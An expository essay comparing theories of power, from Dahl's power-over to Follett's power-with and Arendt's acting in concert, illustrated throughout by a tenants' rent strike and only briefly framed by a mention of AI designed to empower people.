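# Power-with and power as capacity: Follett, Arendt, Hartsock, Held and Allen, and what their views imply for AI built to empower people

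## Power over others and power to act: the dispute

Social and political theorists have never agreed on what power is. Much of social science uses the word for power-over, the ability of one person or group to constrain or direct what another does. Other writers start from power-to, the ability of an agent to bring about an end, and some of them care most about power-with, the ability of a group to act together for an end its members share. The main figures here are Mary Parker Follett, an American who wrote about organisations in the 1920s; Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who saw power as people acting in concert; and the feminist theorists Nancy Hartsock, Virginia Held and Amy Allen. Allen defined power-over, power-to and power-with separately. Feminist and development writers use the same terms to discuss empowerment, the process by which people gain the ability to direct their own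 lives, alone or together. The dispute also matters for recent proposals to build AI systems whose objective is to empower humans, because whoever writes such an objective has to decide what it means to have power.

Suppose a landlord has ten tenants and a leaking roof. He will fix the roof if at least six of them withhold their rent, but not if fewer do. If one tenant withholds alone, he will evict her. Who has power in this building, and to do what, depends on which definition of power is used.

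### Power as getting others to comply

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power-over. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his definition of power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Another of his formulations, which appears in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, covers "a man or a number of men", so a group can have power too. The landlord has power over any tenant who acts alone, but six tenants acting together have power over him.

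Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to make this idea precise enough to measure. He began from an intuition: one actor has power over another so far as the first can get the second to do what the second "would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all keep to the right, because they were going to anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have power. Dahl then put a number on the difference. Let p1 be the probability that B does a certain thing when A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and by those means, is

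M = p1 − p2

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M, the change in probability, is 0. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

This measure gives an odd result for the tenants. Six who withhold rent together move the landlord from certainly not repairing the roof to certainly repairing it, so as a group they have an M of 1, the highest possible value. But one tenant's withholding changes what he does only if exactly five others are also withholding. If fewer are, the strike fails even if she joins, and if more are, he repairs the roof whether she joins or not. In a rent strike of seven, each striker therefore has an M of 0, while the seven together have an M of 1. Dahl allowed groups to count as actors, so this doesn't contradict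 his scheme, but it means that adding up the members' power doesn't give the group's power.

Dahl's critics widened his account but still treated power as power over others. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), objected that a researcher who studies only open decisions will miss the people who stop awkward questions from coming up. Someone may harm others without winning a vote, by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep an issue out of public debate. Suppose the landlord chairs the residents' meeting, and the residents by custom never discuss the building there. A researcher using Dahl's method would find no conflict in the minutes and conclude that no one had exercised power.

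A year later Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named this practice nondecision-making and set out strict conditions for a power relationship. A and B must be in conflict over values or a course of action, and B must comply for fear that A will take away something B values more than what defiance would gain. They give the example of an armed sentry. A soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries, not because of the gun, is responding to authority. An intruder who ignores the order and is shot dead has met with force, which the sentry uses because power has failed. By these standards the landlord exercises power each month that a tenant pays for fear of eviction. When he evicts a tenant, he is using force because his power over that tenant has failed, though the eviction may make his threats more credible to the other nine.

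The political theorist Steven Lukes went further in a 1974 essay, which he reprinted and partly retracted in *Power* (Lukes 2005). He thought his predecessors were wrong to require an observable conflict, or even a grievance, before they would say that power had been exercised. The most effective use of power may be to shape what people notice and want, so that they accept their place and form no grievance. For example, tenants might come to think that leaking roofs are simply part of renting. This would be a case of such power if their landlord, or landlords in general, had helped to make them think so. Lukes accepted that anyone who claims this must give grounds for saying that the tenants would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that prevented it. He relied on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted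 and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary, where US Steel was the dominant employer, waited until 1962.

Lukes argued that the three accounts, despite their differences, apply the same underlying concept, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". Power is therefore still exercised over others, and it is always bad for them. The assumption that power is exercised over others was also common outside political science. *Studies in Social Power*, a collection of psychological research, treats power throughout as the ability of one person or group to influence or control some aspect of another.

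### Power as being able

The rival tradition defines power as ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century described a person's power as his "present means" to obtain "some future apparent Good". In 1972 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin reached a similar view from the word's etymology. She noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean to be able, and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal", whatever makes somebody able to do something. Neither definition mentions power over another person.

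On Pitkin's definition, no single tenant has the power to get the roof mended, but six of them acting together do. Hobbes's account of power as means needs more careful application, because every tenant has a month's rent to withhold. Six tenants who withhold it together get the roof mended, but a tenant who withholds it alone is evicted.

Lukes rejected definitions of this kind in 1974. He argued that they leave out conflict and the main reason for studying power, which is to find out how some people secure the compliance of others. He also saw no advantage in them, since the word "influence" adequately describes how people affect one another when they cooperate and their interests do not clash.

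The claim about influence looks weak in the tenants' case. "Influence" may describe how one tenant talks another into joining the strike, but it does not describe the ability the six then have to get repairs, which none of them had before. A definition of power as power-over covers that ability, but only because there is a landlord to overcome. If the neighbours wanted to carry an old boiler down the stairs, and the job took six people, they would have much the same sort of joint ability, but Lukes in 1974 would not have counted it as power.

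By 2005 Lukes had changed his mind. He wrote that defining power through harm to people's interests had been a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because a person can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. On his revised view, power over others is one kind of power-to, the ability to have others in your power by constraining their choices.

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks it follows almost from grammar that power-over is a kind of power-to. In Dahl's definition A "can" get B to do something, and "can" means "has the power to", so the definition of power-over already includes power-to. That seems right, but a person may agree that power-over is one kind of ability and still think it the kind that most needs studying, as Lukes eventually did. Some writers also hold that power-over and power-to are different concepts, which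 no single account should try to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pitkin among them, although Parietti credits her with the first version of his argument.

If power is a capacity, someone can have it without exercising it. Lukes, building on a distinction by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, describes two ways of mistaking power for something else. The "exercise fallacy" equates power with its exercise, so that the powerful are whoever wins contested decisions. The "vehicle fallacy" equates it with resources such as wealth or weapons. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam, but Lukes denies that this amounted to power. A landlord who has evicted nobody for ten years, because no tenant has dared to withhold rent, is no weaker for it and if anything is stronger, since he gets his rent without having to evict anyone. Lukes makes a similar point about US Steel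 in Gary, whose power could consist in doing nothing.

Lukes allows that a group can have power if it has no coordination problem or can overcome the one it has. Tenants who have not yet organised may therefore have power, depending on whether they could organise. Ten tenants who know and trust one another plausibly have the power to get the roof mended, even in a month when all ten pay their rent. Ten strangers who cannot reach one another, and who each expect to strike alone, do not have that power, though they have the same rent money and outnumber the landlord by just as much. On a capacity view, then, trust and a means of communication may be part of a group's power, and they cannot be measured by counting its members or its money.

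### Domination and the feminist uses of "power"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "domination" in a general sense, for power-over that is unjust or oppressive. On this definition, the landlord's power over his tenants is not enough to count as domination. One also has to make the moral argument that he wrongs them, which is easy if he uses eviction to avoid mending a roof. Republican political philosophers use the word for power-over that nothing checks, so on their usage even a kindly landlord dominates his tenants if he is free to evict them at will.

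The same entry describes three understandings of power in feminist writing. Some feminists treat power as a resource that men have more than their share of. Some treat it as domination, and study how men's power over women works and how it combines with racism and class. Others treat it as empowerment, and focus on what women become able to do. Susan Moller Okin takes the resource view in *Justice, Gender, and the Family*, where she lists power, along with work, prestige, self-esteem, opportunities for self-development and security, among the "critical social goods" that marriage divides unequally between husbands and wives.

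Iris Marion Young thought the resource view was fundamentally mistaken. She argued that power is a relation, so it can't be distributed the way goods can. Treating power as something people have shares of also draws attention to pairs, such as a husband and wife, and away from the institutions that shape what each can do to the other. It makes power seem static, though power exists only in ongoing interactions between people. It also encourages the idea that domination means a few people hold most of the power, whereas Young held that in a society like the United States, power is widely dispersed and yet domination persists.

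The building illustrates her point about relations. If each tenant had an extra thousand dollars, each would be better off, but a tenant who went on strike alone would still lose her home and the roof would still leak, because what she can do to the landlord depends on nine other people. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point about states in 1963. They suggested that the United States may have mistaken the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's side during the Chinese civil war.

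The claim that power exists only in action is harder to accept. Taken strictly, it would mean that a landlord who has not had to threaten anyone in years has no power over the tenants, even if they all pay out of fear. Young could answer that the fear and the monthly payments are the continuing process she had in mind, but her view would then be close to the view that power is a capacity. Her argument also doesn't show that redistribution is useless. A law that bars eviction for withheld rent gives every tenant a different standing towards the landlord.

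### What counts as a remedy

The choice of definition matters most when someone proposes a remedy for the tenants' situation. If their trouble is the landlord's power over them, the statute is a good remedy, because he can no longer evict anyone for striking. A tenant who strikes alone still has a leaking roof, however, because the landlord makes repairs only when six strike. The statute helps with the roof indirectly, by making it less frightening to be among the first to join. If their trouble is instead what they are unable to do, the test is whether they can get the roof mended. Quite different measures pass that test, including a tenants' association and a city fund that mends roofs on request, although the fund leaves the landlord's power to evict unchanged and gives the tenants no practice in acting together.

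The political philosopher Peter Morriss, whose work Lukes discusses at length, insists that lacking power and being in someone's power are separate complaints, and that people may suffer either without the other. Morriss thinks we can condemn a social arrangement simply because a different one would have given people more power to meet their needs, without having to find anyone to blame.

Lukes agrees that it is a mistake to suppose that the powerful have engineered every case of powerlessness, and he calls this mistake "the paranoid fallacy". But he does not think the complaints are so easy to separate in practice, and his own example is housing. In large cities many people of ordinary means cannot find a decent home they can afford. The problem is structural in this respect, since renters, lenders, developers and planners all pursue their own interests and nobody intends the result. Yet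 discriminating landlords and corrupt officials shut people out deliberately. Lukes also holds that politicians who could remedy the problem but fail to are powerful to that extent, because they are responsible for what they leave undone.

This gives the tenants more people to complain to, but it does not cover cases where nobody can help. If the landlord is bankrupt, the city has no money, and a strike by all ten tenants would achieve nothing, the tenants still cannot get the roof mended. On a capacity definition, they lack that power. Someone who looks only for power-over will find nobody whose power explains the lack. Lukes speaks here of structural limits to power, and suggests that we tend to regard powerlessness as misfortune rather than injustice when no one could reduce it. Morriss would still blame the arrangement if a different one would have left the tenants able to get their roof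 mended.

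## Follett: power-with through joining interests

Mary Parker Follett (1868–1933) contrasted power-over with power-with in her book *Creative Experience* (1924) and her 1925 lecture "Power". In the lecture she defined power as the ability to make things happen, and so treated it as a capacity. She said that people who talk about power usually mean power-over, but that it was also possible to develop power-with, "a jointly developed power". In *Creative Experience* she described it as "coactive control" rather than coercive control. She thought people spent too much effort on deciding who should hold power and too little on learning how to create more of it. Pansardi and Bindi report in *The new concepts of power?* that recent writers treat power-with as a concept in its own right.

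Whipps (2014), in *A Pragmatist Reading of Mary Parker Follett’s Integrative Process*, recounts that Follett came to the idea through community work. After studying political history at the Harvard Annex (later Radcliffe College), she started a debating club in Boston's Roxbury neighbourhood. It grew into a community centre, and in 1911 she helped to open another in an East Boston high school. In *The New State* (1918) she argued that democracy should rest on neighbourhood groups whose members work out decisions together, rather than on majority votes. She joined the Massachusetts Minimum Wage Board in 1920, and after *Creative Experience* came out, businesses began asking her to help with labour disputes. "I am giving my experience," she told a Harvard seminar in 1927. Her evidence is mostly incidents she had seen or taken part in, which can show that a method is possible but not how often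 it works.

### How a conflict becomes joint power

Follett thought joint power grows out of disagreement. In *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture from the same series as "Power", Follett (1925) asked her audience to think of conflict as simply a difference of opinions or interests, neither good nor bad. Engineers try to eliminate friction, but they also depend on it, since a belt cannot turn a pulley without it. She thought businesses could use their disagreements in the same way.

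Follett described three ways of dealing with a conflict. The easiest is domination, by which she meant any victory of one side over the other, just or unjust. She thought such victories seldom lasted, and pointed to what had happened since the First World War. In a compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants so that the interrupted activity can go on. She thought this was unstable too, because people who give up part of what they want will later try to get all of it, and the conflict returns in another form. The third way, which she called integration, is to find a solution that has a place for both desires, so neither side sacrifices anything.

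In her best-known example, Follett and another reader were in a small room in the Harvard library. He wanted the window open, and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett had only wanted to keep the north wind from blowing on her, and the other reader had only wanted more air, from whichever window. Leaving the first window half open would have been a compromise, because she would have felt some draught and he would have had less air.

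They could find this solution only because each learned why the other cared about the window. As long as the two readers argued about one window, each could only win, lose or compromise. Follett's first rule for integration was to "put your cards on the table", which means separating a person's demand from the want behind it. This can be hard because people sometimes hide their motives or do not know them. Follett compared it to psychiatry, where the doctor cannot help a patient who does not honestly want his conflict to end. She also advised people to break a large dispute into parts, as managers already did with other business problems.

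It is less obvious that the two readers gained any joint power. Either of them could have opened a window in the next room without help. But neither could settle the matter alone, because the other could always change the first window back. By talking, they reached an arrangement that neither had any reason to undo. They still wanted different things, so if power-with requires a shared end, that end was the arrangement.

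The tenants with the leaking roof could gain more from the same procedure. Suppose five of them are ready to withhold rent and a sixth refuses. If they only press her to join, either she gives in or the strike fails. Suppose instead she explains that she supports the strike but fears the others will back out and leave her to face eviction. They could then agree to hand their rent to a trusted neighbour, who will return it before it is due unless six people have handed theirs in. She no longer risks striking alone, the others have their sixth striker, and together they can get the roof mended, which none of them could do before. Follett did not discuss a case like this, but it follows her steps.

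### Circular response and the law of the situation

Follett used the term "circular response" for the way two people dealing with each other each change the situation the other is responding to. Whipps quotes her formula: "When you get to a situation it becomes what it was plus you". Before Follett spoke, the other reader was dealing with a stuffy room. Once she spoke, he was also dealing with a woman who disliked draughts, and his reply then changed the situation for her. Follett took the idea as far as denying that separate egos exist.

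Even without going that far, we can see a difficulty with Dahl's measure of one person's power over another. It works for a teacher who threatens to fail a student. But in the library, each reader changed what the other was asking for, and measuring either reader's power over the other would not measure what they could do together.

Follett applied this thinking to orders at work through what she called the "law of the situation." She thought a manager and a worker should study the job together and both take their orders from what it requires, not from the manager's will. Suppose a machine is overheating. Ordinarily the foreman tells the machinist to slow it down, and she obeys because he is the foreman. On Follett's plan they both look at the temperature gauge and see that the machine has to run more slowly. The foreman isn't exercising power over the machinist, because he would also have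 had to slow the machine down if he had been running it.

The publisher of Follett's *Dynamic Administration*, a posthumous collection of her papers, presents the law of the situation as a way to repair scientific management. Proponents of that movement studied each job to find the best method, but managers tended to impose the results. Follett wanted leaders and subordinates to collaborate the way leaders of equal rank usually already did.

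In *Constructive Conflict*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the hosts recall struggling with what a situation is in Follett's law of the situation, and who determines it. The answers are easy when a machine is overheating. But suppose a manager says that falling sales require layoffs, and the workers reply that the firm has just paid its shareholders a large dividend. Both statements may be true, and the dispute is partly about which of them belongs in a description of the situation. If only the manager has the account books, his description will probably prevail. The law can replace a personal order only where both sides have access to the facts and roughly agree on what matters.

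### Where integration fails

Follett accepted that people could not integrate every conflict. She gave the example of two men who want to marry the same woman. "I do not say that there is no tragedy in life," she said, but she claimed that people could often integrate where they now compromise.

Money causes the same trouble in a milder form. The landlord would like to avoid paying for a new roof. If one of the tenants is a roofer, she might do the work in return for a few months' lower rent, and both of them might be better off. But somebody still has to pay for the materials, and every dollar the landlord saves on them is a dollar the tenants pay. Solutions like this can reduce the sum the parties have to divide, but rarely to nothing. The parties will have to settle the rest by compromise, or one side will win.

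A wage dispute that Follett described in the same lecture shows how this affects her rule about openness. The lowest-paid women in a Massachusetts industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Follett complained that the employers still had no idea what the women really thought they should have. But overstating a demand is sensible if the other side will cut any figure it hears. A woman who honestly asks for $14 may get $11. The women could have been candid safely if the employers had stopped bargaining too, but they had no way to make the employers stop. Follett saw part of the problem, writing that both unions and employers' associations would obscure the issues as long as they were on the defensive. That leaves open whether the women, who had more to lose, should have been candid first.

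Openness is more dangerous still when one party can punish the other. If the tenants tell the landlord which of them would withhold rent, and only five would, he learns that he can ignore them and also whom to evict. An employee takes a similar risk if she tells her employer that she really wants a union. The two readers in the library could speak freely because neither had power over the other.

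Negotiation teachers have long used the library story. *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2021) criticizes the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* for crediting her with the story but not with the method she built around it. The story is attractive, but the case is unusually easy because the readers had no fixed sum to divide, neither was the other's boss, and the room next door was empty.

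Some conflicts never reach the first step because nobody raises them. Follett evidently knew that people give in without a fight. *How conflict can be a source of creativity* (2023), an essay on her work, credits her with a longer list of outcomes, which includes voluntary submission by one side as well as victory, compromise and integration. Tenants who have stopped mentioning the roof have submitted in this sense. Bachrach and Baratz would ask who had kept the subject off the agenda. Follett's procedure begins only after a difference has come into the open, so it gives the tenants little help with that question.

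The wants people uncover may also be products of power themselves. Lukes raised this possibility, and the French philosopher Michel Foucault made a more sweeping version of the claim. Pratt (2011), in *American Power*, objects that Foucault leaves people unable to form purposes of their own, so they can only resist or accept the arrangements they live under. He thinks Follett's books of 1918 and 1924 contain the beginnings of a better theory, which people could use both to criticise institutions and to rebuild them. Pratt is partly answering critics who say that pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition to which he assigns Follett, lacks the means to understand the systematic oppression of women and people of color. Whipps, though sympathetic to Follett, observes that she did not take up class, race, gender or immigration, whereas her contemporary Jane Addams did. Follett's theory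 may be usable for Pratt's purpose, but other people would have to do most of the work of applying it.

### Whether power-with disguises managers' control

Managers made up much of Follett's later audience, and the University of Exeter's *FOLLETT, Mary Parker* counts her as a precursor of the human relations movement in management. The historian James Hoopes, in *False Prophets* (2003), accused her and other management thinkers of making managers' control look more democratic than it is. A manager can gain his staff's cooperation by consulting them at length and still do what he had always intended. If he also says the situation demanded his decision, a worker who objects will seem to be arguing with the facts rather than with him.

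Some of Follett's advice could serve such a manager well. She told employers to get beneath the "camouflage" and find out what their employees really wanted, and an employer who knows the least his workers will accept can more easily offer no more than that. Her preference for developing power rather than dividing it could serve the manager too. Domènec Melé and Josep Rosanas, whose work IESE Business School's *Power and authority* (2015) summarises, admire her for looking beyond the question of how to divide power, but a manager who already has most of the power has an obvious reason to prefer that people not discuss that question.

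Follett's writings contain several replies. She did not pretend that managers had given up control, and she said in "Power" that she expected people to reduce power-over but never to get rid of it. Psybertron's blog post *Mary Parker Follett* similarly defends her against the "False Prophets" view on the grounds that she does not deny management's power to enforce its decisions. This clears Follett of dishonesty, but it also confirms that the worker is revealing her interests to a manager who can overrule her.

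A sham consultation fails by Follett's own standard. She listed manipulation by leaders among the obstacles to integration. She also proposed testing any business by whether it stimulates both employers and employees to "a reciprocal activity which will give more than mere adjustment". If only the workers adjust, the firm has power-over, whatever its managers call it. An outsider could apply the test by asking whether the managers have dropped or changed any plan in the past year because of something the workers told them.

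Workers can use the test to expose a sham, but not to end it. An employee who sees through the consultation can say so only to people who can dismiss her. A law against unfair dismissal would make it safer for her to speak, and a union that could strike would give the employer a reason to listen. Both limit the employer's power or give the workers some power over him. Follett hoped for a time when industry would have plenty of conflicts but no strikes. But in the tenants' building, the landlord has little reason to sit down and look for a better solution until six people can withhold their rent.

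## Arendt: power as acting in concert

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) defined power in *On Violence* (1969) as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". Only a group can have power in this sense. Arendt would have said that the six tenants have it as soon as they agree to act together, before any of them has spoken to the landlord. Her concept is therefore close to power-with, except that she did not tie power to any particular end.

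The book grew out of her essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She wrote both during the Vietnam War and the student revolts of the late 1960s, when some on the left praised violence as a way to break the existing order. She had worked out the theory behind her definition a decade earlier.

### Five words for different things

Arendt complained that political scientists used "power", "strength", "force", "authority" and "violence" almost interchangeably. She thought they did so because they cared mainly about who rules whom and saw all five as means of ruling.

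Arendt uses "strength" for something that belongs to a single person or thing. A tenant with steady nerves and a good knowledge of housing law has strength, and she keeps it even if all her neighbours move away. When people speak of a "powerful personality", Arendt thought, they are using a metaphor for strength. She wanted to keep the word "force" for the energy of natural or social movements, such as rain that comes through the roof or a rise in interest rates that leaves the landlord short of money. Earlier, in *The Human Condition* (1958), she had used "force" for what one man can do to others with the means of violence.

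A person has authority when others obey without question, so that neither threats nor arguments are needed. A Catholic priest can give valid absolution while drunk, because the authority belongs to his office. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, as a tyrant would, or by arguing with the child, as he would with an equal. In the tenants' building, a caretaker has authority if everyone clears the stairs when he tells them to, but his authority is at risk once they begin to laugh at him.

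Violence depends on tools, which multiply a person's natural strength. If the landlord sends two men with crowbars to break down a striker's door, he is using violence. Arendt wrote that the extreme form of power is everyone against one person, and the extreme form of violence is one person against everyone, which is impossible without weapons.

She conceded that power and violence usually appear together, and that established power often looks like authority. She gave the example of a New York subway train whose doors failed. The passengers refused when staff asked them to get off, and the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people. Transit staff could not run a railway if they had to persuade the passengers on every train to follow instructions.

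### Why commands are not enough

Arendt argued mainly against the belief, which she found on both left and right, that violence is just the most obvious form of power. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills had called violence "the ultimate kind of power", and she thought Weber's definition of power implied the same. She objected that if power were effective command, nobody would have more of it than a man with a gun, and it would be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a robber's.

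She contrasted this with an older political tradition, which she traced to Athens, Rome and the revolutionaries of the eighteenth century, in which laws and governments rest on the support of citizens. Support is less reliable than obedience at gunpoint, because citizens can withdraw it, but Arendt thought no government could do without it. She took her evidence from revolutions. States have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so if weapons were the source of power, hardly any revolution could succeed. A government keeps its superiority only as long as its soldiers and police will use their weapons for it. When they stop, the weapons change hands, sometimes within hours, as in Hungary in 1956. During the French revolt of May 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany and won over his generals with concessions. Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris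 if he could simply have commanded them.

Even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and stood by one another. Arendt could think of one development that would end this dependence on other people, robot soldiers, which would let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* makes explicit that the robots would have to be perfectly obedient. Her reasoning seems to extend beyond soldiers, since rulers also depend on clerks, guards and drivers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

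The landlord depends on other people too. To evict ten households he needs a court to issue orders, officers to carry them out, a locksmith, and neighbours who do not block the stairs. If enough of them refuse, he has only his own strength.

"Support", however, is a poor description of much ordinary obedience. Suppose all ten tenants detest the landlord, but they all pay because each expects to be alone if she strikes. Arendt wrote that civil obedience is only the outward sign of support and consent, which is false of these tenants. Her earlier book does better by adopting Montesquieu's idea that tyranny rests on isolation, because fear and suspicion keep the tyrant's subjects apart. She also noticed that regimes with no power left may survive for years because nobody tests them. It would be more accurate to say that a ruler needs active help from some people and needs the rest not to act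 together. This still supports her case against equating power with violence, since a ruler cannot use his weapons without the helpers.

### What violence can and cannot do

Arendt thought violence could always destroy power. She saw a textbook confrontation between the two in Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Soviet tanks met nonviolent resistance, and she had little doubt that violence would win such a contest. Gandhi's strategy succeeded against the British, she wrote, but would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. She also held that violence could never create power, even though a gun produces instant obedience.

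The winner also loses, because he no longer has support and must keep using violence in its place. Arendt called it terror when a government keeps ruling by violence after it has destroyed all power. Under terror, informers are everywhere, so nobody can trust anybody. Eventually the government turns on its own supporters, because they too are dangerous to it if they are organised. She thought Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they saw that it would otherwise paralyse the country.

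Similarly, a landlord who has two strikers beaten may well end the rent strike. The tenants may become too frightened to talk to each other on the stairs, and each will pay the rent on time. But he can no longer count on anyone to call him at night when a pipe bursts.

Her claim that violence cannot create power is partly true by definition, since people who move because someone points a gun at them are not acting in concert. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* defends the distinction between violence and power as conceptual, and points out that Arendt knew how often people combine the two. Violence may still lead to power indirectly. The beating might bring the other eight tenants together, and the children of a conquered people might come to support the conqueror's government. Arendt could accept both cases, because the power in them comes from what people do after the violence.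 But then her claim does not settle whether violence can bring political benefits in the long run.

### How power begins and how it lasts

*The Human Condition* explains where the power comes from. People are equals, yet each differs from everyone else who has ever lived, which Arendt called plurality. To act, in her sense, is to begin something that others could not have predicted. When people speak as they act, they also show who they are, not only what they want. Wherever people act and speak together, a "space of appearance" exists between them, in which each can see and hear the others. This space needs no constitution or government, and power keeps it in existence.

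Suppose the ten tenants meet in the laundry room one evening. A retired electrician says water is getting into the meter cupboard. A young mother says she has been evicted once and is afraid it will happen again. A man who has never spoken to the others proposes that they ask for the last inspection report. They arrive as ten people with the same complaint, and by the end of the evening they can say "we" and make plans. Arendt wrote that an agreed purpose holds such a group together, not an identical will. She pointed out that the word "interest" comes from the Latin for being between. The leaking roof is between these tenants because it is outside each of them and gives them all a reason to talk.

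Power of this sort needs few resources. Arendt observed that small, well-organised groups have ruled large empires, and that poor countries have prevailed over rich ones. She seems to disagree with this in *On Violence*, where she wrote that power always needs numbers, while violence can to some extent do without them. The statements are compatible if the number that matters is how many people act together, not how many share a grievance. She also held that people can divide power without reducing it, and that checks and balances may produce more of it so long as they do not end in stalemate. For example, if one tenant keeps the strike fund and another inspects the accounts, cautious neighbours have more reason to join.

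But Arendt also wrote that people's power "vanishes the moment they disperse", and that they cannot store it for emergencies as they can weapons. Taken alone, this would mean that the tenants' power lasts only as long as their meeting.

Her answer was that people can make promises. When people act together, they cannot be sure what they themselves will want tomorrow, and they cannot foresee what will come of their actions among others who are equally free to act. Somebody could reduce this uncertainty by ruling the rest, but promising reduces it while everyone stays free. Arendt compared promises to islands of certainty in an ocean of uncertainty, and warned that they lose their binding power when people try to make them cover the whole future. The tenants can sensibly promise to withhold June's rent and to meet again before July's is due, but a promise to do whatever the association ever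 decides would probably fail at the first hard decision.

Arendt thought people also need to forgive one another, because actions have results that nobody intended. A tenant who panics and breaks a rent strike by paying in June may rejoin the other five strikers in July, if they forgive her.

Institutions keep power available for longer. In *On Violence* Arendt described political institutions as power in material form and said that they decay once people stop upholding them. The tenants' association may acquire a rulebook, a bank account and a list of telephone numbers, which will make the next strike easier to organise. But if nobody comes to its meetings any more, the association has no power, even if it still has all three.

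### Legitimacy and justification

Arendt held that power needs legitimacy, which a group gets from the way its members first came together. When someone challenges the group, it therefore appeals to the past. She thought violence could be justifiable but never legitimate, and that a person who uses it has to justify it by an end that lies in the future. That justification is strongest in self-defence, where the danger is present and the end immediate, and it weakens as the end becomes more distant.

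Arendt denied that power needs justification, because she did not regard it as a means. Governments use power to pursue their aims, but people must be able to act together before they can adopt common aims, and they may keep that ability even as their aims change. She therefore thought that asking about the purpose of power was like asking about the purpose of peace.

If the landlord asks what right the association has to speak for the building, its secretary can answer that all ten tenants had notice of the first meeting and that most of them came. A striker who smashed his windscreen can't defend that by describing a meeting. She has to argue that it was necessary to achieve some goal, and she will convince fewer people if the goal is distant, such as lower rents in ten years. The Hannah Arendt Center adds that citizens who follow the law are recommitting themselves to the original grant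 of power. Tenants do much the same for their association when they keep paying their dues and attending meetings.

However, we can't infer much about what a group will do later from how it began. Suppose the city's landlords meet, freely and as equals, and agree never to rent to anyone who has taken part in a strike. They are acting in concert, and their association seems to have begun the same way the tenants' did. Arendt knew that power could do harm. She wrote that a majority without constitutional limits can suppress the rights of minorities without any violence, and in *The Human Condition* she described the pressure and tricks of cliques as a perverted form of acting together. But her account of legitimacy gives no clear reason to condemn the landlords. The obvious reason to condemn them is what they are doing to the tenants, who had no part in the meeting.

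### Whether she defined conflict away

In 1974, Lukes argued against definitions of power that leave out conflict, particularly Arendt's. He thought she had redefined the word to suit her own theory, and that hardly anyone who studied power was asking her question.

Arendt's evidence from ordinary language is mixed. The phrase "in power" fits her view, since a prime minister who has lost all her supporters is no longer in power. Arendt also noted that the Greek, Latin and German words for power are connected with potential. But these words support a definition of power as power-to, which individuals have as well. To reserve the word "power" for groups, she had to call "a powerful man" a metaphor, and few English speakers would agree. Lukes was right that she was revising the language.

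Arendt's best defence is that her revised definition helps to explain power. The standard definitions identify who can get whom to comply, whereas hers leads us to ask how they became able to. She did not ignore conflict, since almost all her examples are conflicts, in Budapest, Prague, Paris and India. She even describes how power-with and power-over can depend on each other when she remarks that slave masters could hold the slaves down only by acting together.

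Arendt's terms fit threats less well. The landlord who may evict a striker is not yet using violence. He has no authority, because the tenants do not respect him, and he needs no personal strength, because any owner could make the same threat. Arendt would probably have said that he draws on the power of a community that upholds property law. This explains the source of his position well. But the tenant worries about what the landlord will decide, and Dahl's term describes that more directly than any of Arendt's five. Her vocabulary works best as a supplement to the vocabulary of power-over, not a replacement for it.

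### Habermas on strategy and false agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a more sympathetic criticism in a 1976 essay, published in English the following year. He approved of Arendt's attention to how power originates. Weber had instead looked at how individuals use power to achieve a fixed goal, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) explains. Habermas took Arendt to mean that power is the ability to agree on a common course of action in unconstrained communication, and that the people involved treat reaching agreement as an end in itself.

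Habermas objected that this leaves out strategic action, in which people calculate how to get others to do what they want. Parties compete for office, unions bargain and states fight wars, and he complained that Arendt treated all such action as essentially unpolitical. The rent strike supports his objection. The tenants reason with one another in the laundry room, but they pressure the landlord by withholding rent, which makes it too expensive for him to leave the roof unrepaired. An account of their power that covered only their discussions with one another would not explain how the roof gets repaired.

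Arendt could reply that people must first form power before anyone can use it or compete for it. A party that wins an election gains an office, and the office is worth having only while officials and citizens support the institution. She did not deny that governments use their power to pursue goals. She can fairly claim to have explained something strategists depend on, but anyone who wants to know who will win must also study strategy. Habermas came to accept much of this. Flynn describes how he reworked Arendt's concept as "communicative power" and claimed that all political power derives from the communicative power of citizens. *A Case of Communicative Learning* argues that her importance for his whole philosophical project has gone largely unnoticed.

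Habermas also objected that people can agree sincerely and still be the victims of distorted communication, even if nobody threatens them or lies to them. Some questions may never come up, or some people may never get a hearing, and the rest then form convictions they would have rejected in a freer discussion. Habermas thought Arendt had no way to tell such convictions from sound ones. Suppose most of the tenants believe the couple on the top floor damaged the roof, because none of them has seen a surveyor's report. They meet without the couple, speak freely, and agree to shun the couple. By Arendt's definition they have power, although they have blamed the wrong people, which suits the landlord.

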